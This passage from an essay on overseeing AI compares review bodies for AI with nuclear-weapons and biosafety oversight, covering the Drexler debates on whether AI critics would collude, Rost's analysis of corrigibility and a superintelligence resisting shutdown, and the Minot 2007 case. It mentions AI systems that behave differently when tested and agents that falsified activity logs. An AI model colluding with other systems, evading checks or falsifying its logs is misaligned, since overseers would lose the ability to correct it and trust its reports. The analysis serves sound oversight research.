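Some of these conditions work only in combination. Adding critics makes collusion harder if any one of them can expose it. But if a majority is enough to approve a plan, a larger panel also gives a dishonest system more potential allies. Autocrats often keep their inner circles small for the same reason, so that a rebel has fewer people to recruit. Ten copies of one model are likely to respond alike, so they add very little, and a review body should count them as one reviewer.

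Drexler stresses that he needs to show only that some arrangements of capable systems would not collude, while anyone who rejects the whole approach has to show that all of them would. This is logically correct, so one example of an arrangement that fails does not refute him. The argument is less useful to a developer, who has to know whether her particular arrangement is safe. Yudkowsky accepted that some possible group of superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that current training methods would produce one. He also doubted that weaker systems, which might well fail to cooperate, could do enough good before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems limited to bounded tasks could still excel at engineering, planning and testing defences, and could help people prepare for the stronger systems.

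Yudkowsky also thought that building AI systems to detect each other's deceptions was dangerous in itself, because it requires systems that are good at reasoning about deception. He would prefer one system that works on a single engineering problem and never reasons about minds. That would remove the AI critics that Drexler's model depends on.

Researchers can test the empirical part of this dispute by giving AI reviewers a reason to conceal another system's mistake, then counting how many report it under each of the conditions in the table. If models from different developers often conceal the mistake together, Drexler's position becomes much weaker. Reliable reporting would be good evidence about the models tested, but only limited evidence about far more capable ones, which may recognise the test.

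### Plans that reviewers cannot understand

Even if no systems collude, the board may be unable to judge what it reads. Suppose the best vaccine plan relies on chemistry that no board member can follow. The members' votes on it would then reflect only how much they trust the AI advisers.

Drexler suggests that the board should reject plans that come with poor explanations. The models have to write their plans down for other systems to carry out, so the board always has something to read, although he adds that people may not understand everything that software can. Applied strictly, this rule protects the board from plans it knows it does not understand, but not from a plan whose clear and convincing explanation leaves out the dangerous part.

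The rule may also make systems less useful. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to a system's reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow the reasoning even with full access. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, was opaque because its developer claimed trade secrecy. Better tools or a court order can in principle remove opacity, but not incomprehensibility. Rost argues that a system whose advantage comes from reasoning beyond human ability would lose that advantage if people confined it to reasoning they can follow.

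People can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it, as anyone can check a completed sudoku. The ministry can test the vaccine in a clinical trial even if nobody understands how the model designed it. Rost considers an AI system's track record the most promising basis for accepting its authority, much as a parliament judges a central bank by whether inflation stays near its target. But a very capable system might change conditions so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, or influence the figures people use to judge it. A good record also gives no warning of a catastrophe that happens only once.

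Researchers could test how much of this matters for a given task by giving reviewers plans of increasing difficulty, some with planted flaws, and recording how many flaws the reviewers catch with and without AI explanations. The most worrying result would be that explanations make reviewers more confident without helping them catch more flaws.

### One component with all the dangerous capability

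Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, objects to dividing the work at all. He was responding to Drexler's earlier idea of many separate AI services. Soares argues that if each service is too limited, together they will not be able to do anything important. If they can, at least one of them is probably a general intelligence, and its makers face the whole problem of getting it to pursue the goals they intended. In the vaccine example, the system that invents the factory's production process might be capable enough to be dangerous by itself, even if the systems that order the steel have limited abilities.

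Soares wrote his objection as a reply to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real Drexler. Drexler's open agency model divides work among roles, and he says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them, so the model does not require weak components. On this view, a dangerously capable planner is acceptable because it cannot act on its plans and equally capable critics examine them.

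This reply answers the claim that the components must be weak, but it assumes that the critics do not collude with the planner and that the planner can affect the world only through its written plans. If the second assumption holds, stopping a bad plan necessarily stops the harm. Whether a developer can limit a very capable system in this way is an empirical question.

Soares also thinks people using limited services would be too slow, because somebody else would build an undivided system that would cause a disaster first. A committee cannot solve this problem by improving its own procedures, because the danger comes from a developer it does not review. Comparing what divided and undivided systems achieve at the same cost would provide evidence on this point. If dividing the work makes AI systems much slower or less useful, competition will favour developers who do not divide it. Drexler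 himself expects safety to require a degree of human coordination that may be difficult to achieve.

### Rost on radical capability asymmetry

Rost asks more generally which requirements of good government survive when the governed are far less capable than the system that governs them. He imagines a superintelligence with binding authority over one limited field, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or end its role and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes the system tries to do its job, so any failures do not come from hostile intentions, and then tests the arrangement on six dimensions.

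| Dimension | Question | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions, even if it does no harm? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure; better design may help |
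| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it fails? | Structural failure; better design may help |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress; disputed |

Rost calls a failure structural if it arises from the capability gap or the basic arrangement and would remain no matter how well engineers built the system.

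Subsidiarity fails because the system's success gives people reasons to extend its powers. A parliament pleased with the system's treaty inspections might lawfully vote to give it customs checks, then border security. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. The boundary of its field may also be vague enough to stretch. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide where the boundary lies.

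The proposed way to improve resilience is to replace the single system with several that check one another. This is close to Drexler's model and would work only if the systems did not collude. Rost evaluates the single-system case because it is the simplest, so Rost's verdict on resilience does not apply directly to an open agency.

Rost sees a dilemma in corrigibility, which asks a system to accept a shutdown that it could resist. Either the system must want to accept correction, which nobody knows how to guarantee, or its design must make resistance impossible, which nobody has demonstrated for such a capable system. Rost allows that a system might decide, by its own reasoning, that keeping human trust is worthwhile.

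Rost's most important claim for review bodies is that separate checks may begin to fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. But if overseers cannot evaluate what an AI system does, they cannot make sense of its records, judge its answers to their questions, or tell when it deserves a penalty. Rost extends the point to legitimacy and non-domination, which also require people to understand and assess the system's decisions. Adding more committees with the same limitation would do little to correct this common-cause failure.

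Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for these checks to work, so checks that depend on evaluation fail when the gap is radical. The empirical questions are at what point the gap becomes radical for a particular task, and whether better tools for interpreting AI systems can keep moving that point further away.

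Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, also considers the objection that the framework guarantees its own result because it takes its requirements from democratic theories that expect citizens to understand their government. Rost replies that the framework produces mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the accountability requirement, while emergency powers strain the corrigibility requirement. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that its conclusion about legitimacy would hold under a theory that judged governments only by results. Rost accepts that such a theory might be more permissive. The institutions were chosen as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample.

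Some safeguards, such as a spending cap, an expiry date or a rule that two people must release a payment, work the same way whether or not reviewers understand the system or its plans. They can still fail if a capable system finds a way around them, or if people remove them because the system performs so well. But a reviewer's confusion alone does not make them fail, so they give some protection against the shared weakness that Rost describes. An organisation could measure how far its own checks share that weakness by planting faults of increasing difficulty and recording which checks miss each one. If the reviewers, the auditors and the appeals panel all start to miss the same faults at about the same difficulty, the organisation has fewer independent checks than its procedures suggest.

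## Case reports: nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have a longer record of bureaucratic control than almost any other technology that could kill millions of people. In the United States, committees have advised on whether to build them, and strict procedures govern everyone who handles them. The advisers of 1949 understood the physics as well as anyone, and the missile handlers of 2007 only had to read a label. Their checks had no effect for more ordinary reasons than an inability to understand the technology.

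### The committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb

The first atomic bombs got their energy from splitting heavy atoms. The proposed hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding deuterium would make the explosion larger, with no limit except the difficulty of delivering the bomb. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, some American physicists and officials called for an all-out effort to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed nuclear weapons, asked its panel of nine outside scientists and engineers, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to do so.

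Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They heard from the State Department, the Commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but no member would endorse making it a high priority. Six members signed an annex in which they argued that the Super might become a weapon of genocide and that the United States should never produce it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned the weapon, but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

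The advice therefore went further than rejecting a crash programme. Oppenheimer had to explain this in 1954, at his security clearance hearing. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he first denied that the opposition had been unqualified and permanent, then conceded that the majority's annex "opposed the program."

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* reprints their report to President Truman. In it they accepted that the Commission could not finally resolve the question, although it ordinarily took full responsibility for decisions on new types of weapon. Truman passed the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of the secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The advisers met again in December, and none wished to change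 position. On 31 January 1950 the special committee recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal voiced objections, and Truman agreed the same day.

The advisers did well on information, one of the five tests for a review body. Their independence was less secure than it looked. Most had good posts elsewhere (James Conant was president of Harvard), but Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after a hearing in which the charges included his advice on the Super. The committee plainly lacked authority, because it could only advise a Commission that could itself only advise the president on this question.

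The committee also had no technical means of enforcing a refusal. In the same report, it recommended a project to produce neutrons, which could be used to make tritium, an ingredient the Super would almost certainly need. It asked the Commission to understand that the necessary reactors were not intended as a step towards the Super, but only that understanding would have prevented anyone from using them for it.

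Even with the authority to stop the American programme, the committee would have had no control over the Soviet one. The majority argued that Soviet success within a decade was far from certain, and that the United States could retaliate as effectively with its existing atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union did so in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Oppenheimer had changed his mind by then. Work by the physicist Edward Teller in 1951 had made it clear that the bomb was feasible, and Oppenheimer thought the Soviets would inevitably build one. If his colleagues had agreed, the committee might have lifted even a binding veto in less than two years.

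The physicist Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the committee had been basically right. Nobody can test this, because Truman did not take its advice. But the lesson of the case doesn't depend on whether the committee was right. It had no power to refuse, so even perfect judgement would not have given it more effect on the outcome.

### Two people, screened staff and signed records

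Once a weapon exists, the task changes from deciding whether to build it to preventing anyone from moving, damaging or using it without authority. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads cannot serve as the second person.

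In the US Air Force's nuclear weapons storage areas, one member of the handling team controls the single entrance to the shelter, checks that each person is authorised, makes sure everyone receives a safety briefing, and keeps count of those inside. The first two people enter together. Some legal rules now apply the same idea to AI by requiring two people to confirm a system's output. Using two people protects well against a lone saboteur or one person's slip, but much less well against a mistake that both share.

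Personnel screening determines who can be one of the two people. Before certifying someone for nuclear work, the military investigates her background, reviews her medical and service records, and has a responsible officer interview her. Supervisors and medical staff must then report signs that she has become unreliable, such as heavy drinking, and the officer can suspend her. Screening works only if units restrict nuclear work to certified people. In 2005, inspectors at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana found that uncertified bomber crew members had been allowed to handle nuclear code documents.

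Custody records show who is responsible for a weapon at any moment. Every warhead has a serial number. In the Air Force's older practice, the crew that opened the shelter and the crew that towed the weapons away checked these numbers together, and both signed. The towing crew did the same with the crew chief at the aircraft, and the crew chief did so with the aircrew. The last signature showed who had the warhead, and each person had to look at the warhead to sign honestly.

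By 2007 the Air Force had dropped these signatures for bomber weapons, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The Air Force kept them for the warheads of land-based missiles because, it said, those warheads regularly left the base by road, while bomber weapons moved only within the base, for exercises.

### Minot, August 2007

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale. Technicians at Minot replaced the nuclear warheads with inert loads, and B-52 bombers then flew the missiles south, six under each wing. On 30 August a bomber left with nuclear warheads still in the six missiles under one wing.

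In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Douglas Raaberg traced the mistake to a schedule change, in which the munitions squadron replaced one of the two planned pylons with another. Schedulers entered the change in a detailed list of jobs but not in the slides that a very junior airman prepared for meetings. Technicians made the substitute pylon safe to fly, but the slides still listed the original, which still held its warheads. The following week's formal schedule repeated the error and ordered the wrong pylon out of storage. An officer signed the cover page without reviewing the complete schedule, and the wing commander approved it.

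Several checks should have caught this. To see what a missile carried, a handler had to shine a torch through a small window and read the label inside.

| Who | What the procedure required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the shelter | Read the label on every missile before any other work | Did not complete the check |
| Tow driver | Read the labels again before hitching the trailer | Did not read them |
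| Munitions control room | Look up the pylon's status before allowing it to move | Gave permission without looking |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Read the labels before accepting the load | Did not read them |
| Bomber's navigator | Read the labels on both pylons | Read one, on the inert pylon |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the log recorded the navigator's inspection | Did not confirm it |

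The first check should take about 45 minutes, but the pylon left the shelter only 22 minutes after the shelter was opened. To save time, crews had got into the habit of hitching the trailer during the check. The pylon also had no sign marking it as inert, although the one beside it on the flight line did. Crews had once put placards on several sides of an inert pylon and orange cones around it, but at Minot they had come to use only sheets of paper.

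Only the head of the maintenance bay noticed the mistake. While the handling team was at the shelters, she phoned the team's supervisor to say that the pylon had never been through her shop and was not ready. He looked at a schedule, which did not list the pylon, and called the team. They told him that he had the wrong schedule and that their section chief had written the pylon on his whiteboard. The supervisor checked the whiteboard and another schedule, which both listed it, and never called her back. But the chief had copied his whiteboard from notes of a meeting that used the faulty slides, so the whiteboard was not an independent check on them. Raaberg was sure that the head of the maintenance bay would have stopped the move if the supervisor had told her what he had found.

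The crew that attached the pylons confirmed that every missile was switched to safe, but its manuals did not require it to check for a warhead. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) found that a status check had disappeared from the loading checklist sometime in the previous ten years, with no indication that headquarters knew.

According to a U.S. Air Force timeline, the warheads went unrecognised for nearly 36 hours. They left the shelter at 9.12 on the morning of 29 August and spent the night on the bomber at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. The bomber landed at Barksdale at 11.23 the next morning and stood there for about nine hours. At around 8.40 that evening, a Barksdale crew followed the procedure, read the labels and raised the alarm.

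### Why so many people skipped the same check

Raaberg told the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that about 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do. The crews did not fail independently, because they all believed the missiles were inert. If that belief is enough to make everyone careless, the chance that every crew fails is roughly the chance that the schedule is wrong. The two-person rule could not prevent this common-cause failure, because the several people who went into the shelter together shared the same false belief. Nobody enforced the nuclear rules on the flight line, because nobody knew they applied.

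There were other reasons too. The control room had tracking software that still listed the warheads, but the controllers' supervisor had never trained them to use it for this. The navigator said his training had covered only spot checks, though most witnesses thought even a spot check should include both pylons. The Defense Science Board interviewed other crews and found that some did not think "verify" in their checklists meant physically looking.

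Formal inspections had given little warning. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996, with one failure in 2003. The Air Force could schedule such inspections up to 18 months ahead, which let commanders put forward their best people and equipment. A surprise evaluation in June 2007 revealed more, when a two-person handling crew failed on shelter access and the missile check. The base did not correct the weakness in time, and the sergeant from that crew was doing the same job when the warheads left storage two months later.

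The investigators disagreed about how far the problem extended. Air Force witnesses blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group at the two bases. The U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) concluded that the service's nuclear safety and security were sound but needed strengthening. The Defense Science Board blamed a decline in attention to nuclear weapons across the Defense Department since the end of the Cold War. The most senior officers who worked mainly on nuclear forces were four-star generals in 1990, but colonels in the same commands by 2007. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on nuclear work.

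The decline in attention is a plausible explanation, but also one that suited people who wanted more money and status for nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticizes a later task force for drifting from fixing the handling problems to promoting nuclear weapons. No investigation compared how often crews skipped checks in 1990 and in 2007, so the size of any decline is unknown. The account of which checks failed at Minot is much firmer because it rests on logs, camera images and more than 70 interviews.

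### What 80 years without an accidental detonation can prove

No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident or without authorization since 1945. That record is impressive, given that crews have stored, moved and flown tens of thousands of weapons, but it is weak evidence that the risk is very low. If the chance of such an explosion were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of going 80 years without one. Even at 3.7 per cent a year, the chance would be about one in twenty.

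The near misses suggest that some of the record is luck. The New Atlantis (2008) describes an accident in the 1960s, when Robert McNamara was defence secretary, in which several of a bomb's safety switches apparently failed. McNamara later recalled that the arming mechanism had six or seven steps to go through and "it went through all but one." The last step is there for such cases, but if one cause could defeat all the others, nobody should assume that the last was independent of it.

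Bomber accidents in 1966 and 1968 set off the conventional explosives in nuclear weapons and scattered plutonium, but did not cause a nuclear explosion. The warheads flown from Minot contained a newer explosive designed to resist fire and impact, and the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles. After the handling procedures failed, this engineering kept the people of Minot and Barksdale safe during those 36 hours. Weapon design, procedures and luck have all helped prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and the contribution of procedures is hard to measure because there is no comparable stockpile without them.

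The record of near misses is also incomplete. The Pentagon's usual policy is not to confirm where nuclear weapons are, and the Arms Control Association reported that the Air Force secretary made a "one-time exception" to acknowledge what the Minot bomber had carried. Some failures go unrecorded even inside the Air Force. When a crew skips the label check on a missile that really is inert, nothing happens and nobody writes a report. Minot's crews may have skipped that check dozens of times before they skipped it on missiles that were nuclear-armed.

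### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of these practices would suit AI developers. A model's learned parameters are stored in files, and a developer can require two people to approve access to these files, screen those people and record each transfer. The Minot failures could also occur at an AI company, where reviewers can just as easily share a false belief or copy one another's paperwork.

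The hydrogen bomb decision is a less exact precedent. The General Advisory Committee could point out that the Super had no known or foreseen use outside war, so refusing it would not deprive the public of a useful product. A committee that refuses to release a dangerous AI model may also be withholding a medical tool and giving up a large part of the company's income. Fermi and Rabi also thought it highly probable that one country could detect another's bomb test without inspections. A training run uses a lot of electricity, but it produces no blast or fallout from which outsiders could tell what was built.

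Custody differs even more, because a warhead does nothing by itself. The six warheads stayed where people had put them for a day and a half, and the mistake did no physical harm, so a lost warhead can still be found in time even when the search starts late. The wholesaler's payment agent described earlier would have sent around 450 payments in one and a half working days. An AI agent that nobody is watching may have finished the damage before anyone discovers the mistake.

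Counting inventory is also less useful for detecting theft of AI models than of warheads. After Minot, the Air Force counted its entire stockpile and found no other discrepancies. The count was reassuring because a stolen warhead would be missing from the count, and making another requires rare materials and specialised factories. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a developer's inventory can be correct even after the model has been stolen. Custody rules for AI therefore have to control every opportunity to copy the files, and recovering one stolen copy would not show that there were no others.

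Finally, an AI system may adapt to its reviewers, which a warhead cannot do. The Barksdale crew settled the question by reading the label behind the window, which was the same whether or not anyone looked. An AI system may have learned from documents or experience what its reviewers look for, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. If an agent had falsified its activity log, as agents did in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, two honest and well-trained people could check the log carefully together and still approve it.

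## Case reports: biological research

Researchers who bypassed the committees that have reviewed genetic engineering since the 1970s usually risked losing their funding, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, made review a condition of its grants. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb had nothing to withhold. The genetic engineering committees also started early, when the technique was about a year old and nobody had yet sold a product made with it.

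### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread.

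Berg's group could not enforce the moratorium, yet there were no known violations. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of their heads knew the signatories, and the letter asked researchers to wait only until a conference could discuss the risks.

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated hazard, and that a few experiments should still wait. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Most of the people making the decisions also wanted to do the experiments, so they were well informed but not very independent.

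NIH formed the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the committee published guidelines in 1976 that required NIH-funded institutions to set up local biosafety committees.

### How an experiment got its classification

The guidelines combined physical and biological barriers. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working practices, to P4, which had airlocks, sealed cabinets and treated exhaust air. Biological containment relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, counted as EK1. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under natural conditions. An EK3 strain met the same standard, but its containment had been confirmed by tests on animals or people.

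A researcher looked up her experiment in the guidelines by the source of the DNA. To copy random fragments of mouse DNA in *E. coli*, she needed P3 and EK2. Monkey DNA was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people, so it required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as copying the gene for botulinum toxin.

The researcher proposed the classification herself. Her university's committee confirmed that she had the right facilities and training, and the scientists who judged her grant application checked the classification. NIH and its advisory committee handled the difficult cases and certified the weakened strains.

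Scientists complied with the NIH guidelines largely because they needed NIH grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and lost NIH funding for it. Companies did not depend on these grants and followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to make the guidelines binding on companies but passed none.

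The threat of losing a grant did not prevent every breach. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and started again, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from a journalist. Laboratories were competing to make a medical product worth a great deal of money, which nobody had been close to making in 1974.

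### Relaxing the rules

The first classifications were mostly educated guesses. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the *E. coli* strain K-12 could not realistically become an epidemic strain. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The mice were far less likely to become infected this way than from the virus itself.

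NIH lowered the required containment in 1979 and again in 1980, until most work with the bacterium E. coli K-12 was allowed in an ordinary laboratory. It also passed most approvals to the local committees. In 1982 the advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but kept them mandatory for grant holders. NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials in 2019.

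The committee started with strict rules, waited for experiments to test its assumptions, and relaxed them when the results were reassuring. This is good evidence that a review body can learn, but much weaker evidence that the committee prevented accidents. If K-12 was nearly harmless, a careless committee would have had the same safety record. Relaxing the rules also suited almost every scientist involved, so the episode does not show whether the same people would have tightened them if the results had been worrying.

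### The bird flu papers

Review is harder when an experiment may make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers do this work, called gain-of-function research, to learn which changes to watch for in wild viruses and to help design vaccines. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Wild H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not pass easily from person to person.

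The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, reviewed the two papers before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. By then NIH had paid for the experiments and the viruses existed, so even a binding refusal could only have kept the methods from spreading.

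The board reconsidered in March 2012 and voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers described the risks more clearly, and Fouchier explained that his ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The government had also found no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result, but NIH denied this.

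Fouchier's paper would have failed if a third of the members had been enough to block publication, but the board could only advise. The Dutch government had more direct power. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the paper to *Science*, and it granted him one.

Flu researchers had by then stopped this work voluntarily. They announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 but did not end it until a year later. As in 1974, a small group of people who knew each other could agree to wait and also decide when to resume.

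### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. This affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH added an extra review before the final decision on such grants (The Verge Today, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017).

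Under the new framework, NIH staff had to refer a proposal to a health department committee if the work was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. There may have been very few dangerous proposals, researchers may have avoided writing them, or NIH staff may have failed to refer proposals that met the definition. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent check of the proposals that never reached the committee.

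An earlier case suggests that screening could be weak. In 2016, during the pause, an NIH group considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes members who discussed their concerns but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, and its reading of the emails is hostile.

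The conditions that NIH attached to the grant are less disputed. The grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had to stop and notify NIH if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the claim. NIH also said that these viruses could not have become the virus that caused the pandemic. The requirement to stop was clear, but NIH depended on the researchers to report when it applied.

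### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

A stricter policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that universities had already prepared for it when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May. The order told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argued that decades of earlier policies had lacked enforcement, transparency and oversight from the top. According to the University of Maine, NIH told all its grant holders to review their ongoing work.

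The United States Government (2026) approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or evade vaccines. Research that might have such a result needs review first. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy as a change from a limited list of regulated pathogens to a judgement about consequences.

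The researcher first decides whether her proposal falls under either definition and signs a statement of her decision. If it might, she and a local review entity of at least five people assess the risks and benefits. A single federal board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The local reviewers must have no conflict of interest, but they prepare the assessment with the researcher whose work they are reviewing. The federal board therefore needs other information to do more than check their joint account.

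The policy's most important addition is an audit of researchers' claims that their proposals are harmless. Each year the board may check up to 25 per cent of these claims, chosen at random, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't require a minimum number of checks, and the threat weakens if the board checks less often. An auditor who sees only the proposal will also miss anything the researcher left out.

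A researcher can lose funding for failing to recognise that her work has become dangerous, even if she did not lie. This gives her a reason to declare any work she is unsure about, so the federal board may receive far more cases than its predecessor did. Vague definitions would increase the number further. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording could make the rules more confusing.

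Critics also dispute the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks and would prefer spending on safer facilities and training. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this kind of research, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, noting that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and puts the responsibility on the researcher.

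The deadlines are 18 October 2026 for the federal board, 17 November for the agencies' guidance and 16 January 2027 for the local review entities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The ban still does not cover privately funded research. In November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed such research among the matters an interagency group would explore.

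### How well the local committees work

NIH requires each local biosafety committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. Ethics committees for research on people also have outside members. Membership rules do not ensure that a committee meets, however. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked institutions across the United States for their biosafety committees' minutes and found that some committees rarely or never met.

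The group later used records requests to expose a more serious failure at Texas A&M University. A worker there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory in 2006, and the university had broken the law by not reporting the infection. In 2007 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The case shows that outsiders with access to records can find failures that a local committee and its institution have not reported, but it does not show how common such failures are.

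There is little direct evidence on how many hazardous proposals the committees catch. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a 2024 survey of biosafety professionals and committee contacts, which 541 of 1,096 people answered at least partly. The survey asked them to rate effectiveness on a five-point scale, but such ratings measure the confidence of people who work in the system.

When several institutions collaborate on a project, each one's committee generally has to approve it, and repeating the review may add little. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) argues that this can add cost and delay "without evidence of increased safety or protections", and proposes an agreement that lets one committee review the project for all the institutions. This makes sense if the committees would all read the protocol the same way, but somebody still has to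 inspect each laboratory.

Expertise is another problem. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* argues that committees need specific knowledge to judge how others might misuse research, and that simpler review of low-risk projects may reduce "oversight fatigue". Reviewing routine work on cell lines leaves a committee with less attention for riskier projects, such as those that modify a flu virus.

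In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old. NIH (2026) compares the current rules with the draft:

| | Current rules | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk research that needs approval | The committee may not delegate its review | One member or a few may approve specified classes |
| Incident reports | Significant incidents go to NIH; the public can request the reports | Only the more serious go to NIH; institutions must post all reports online |
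| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | NIH decides the first requests for the most dangerous pathogens; local committees may decide for less dangerous ones |

The draft would save the full committee's time for harder cases. Public reports would make it easier to notice an institution that never records an accident, though they would still omit anything that staff failed to report. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the rules would also cover privately funded biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH money. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so local committees still follow the old guidelines.

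### The comparison with AI models used inside a company

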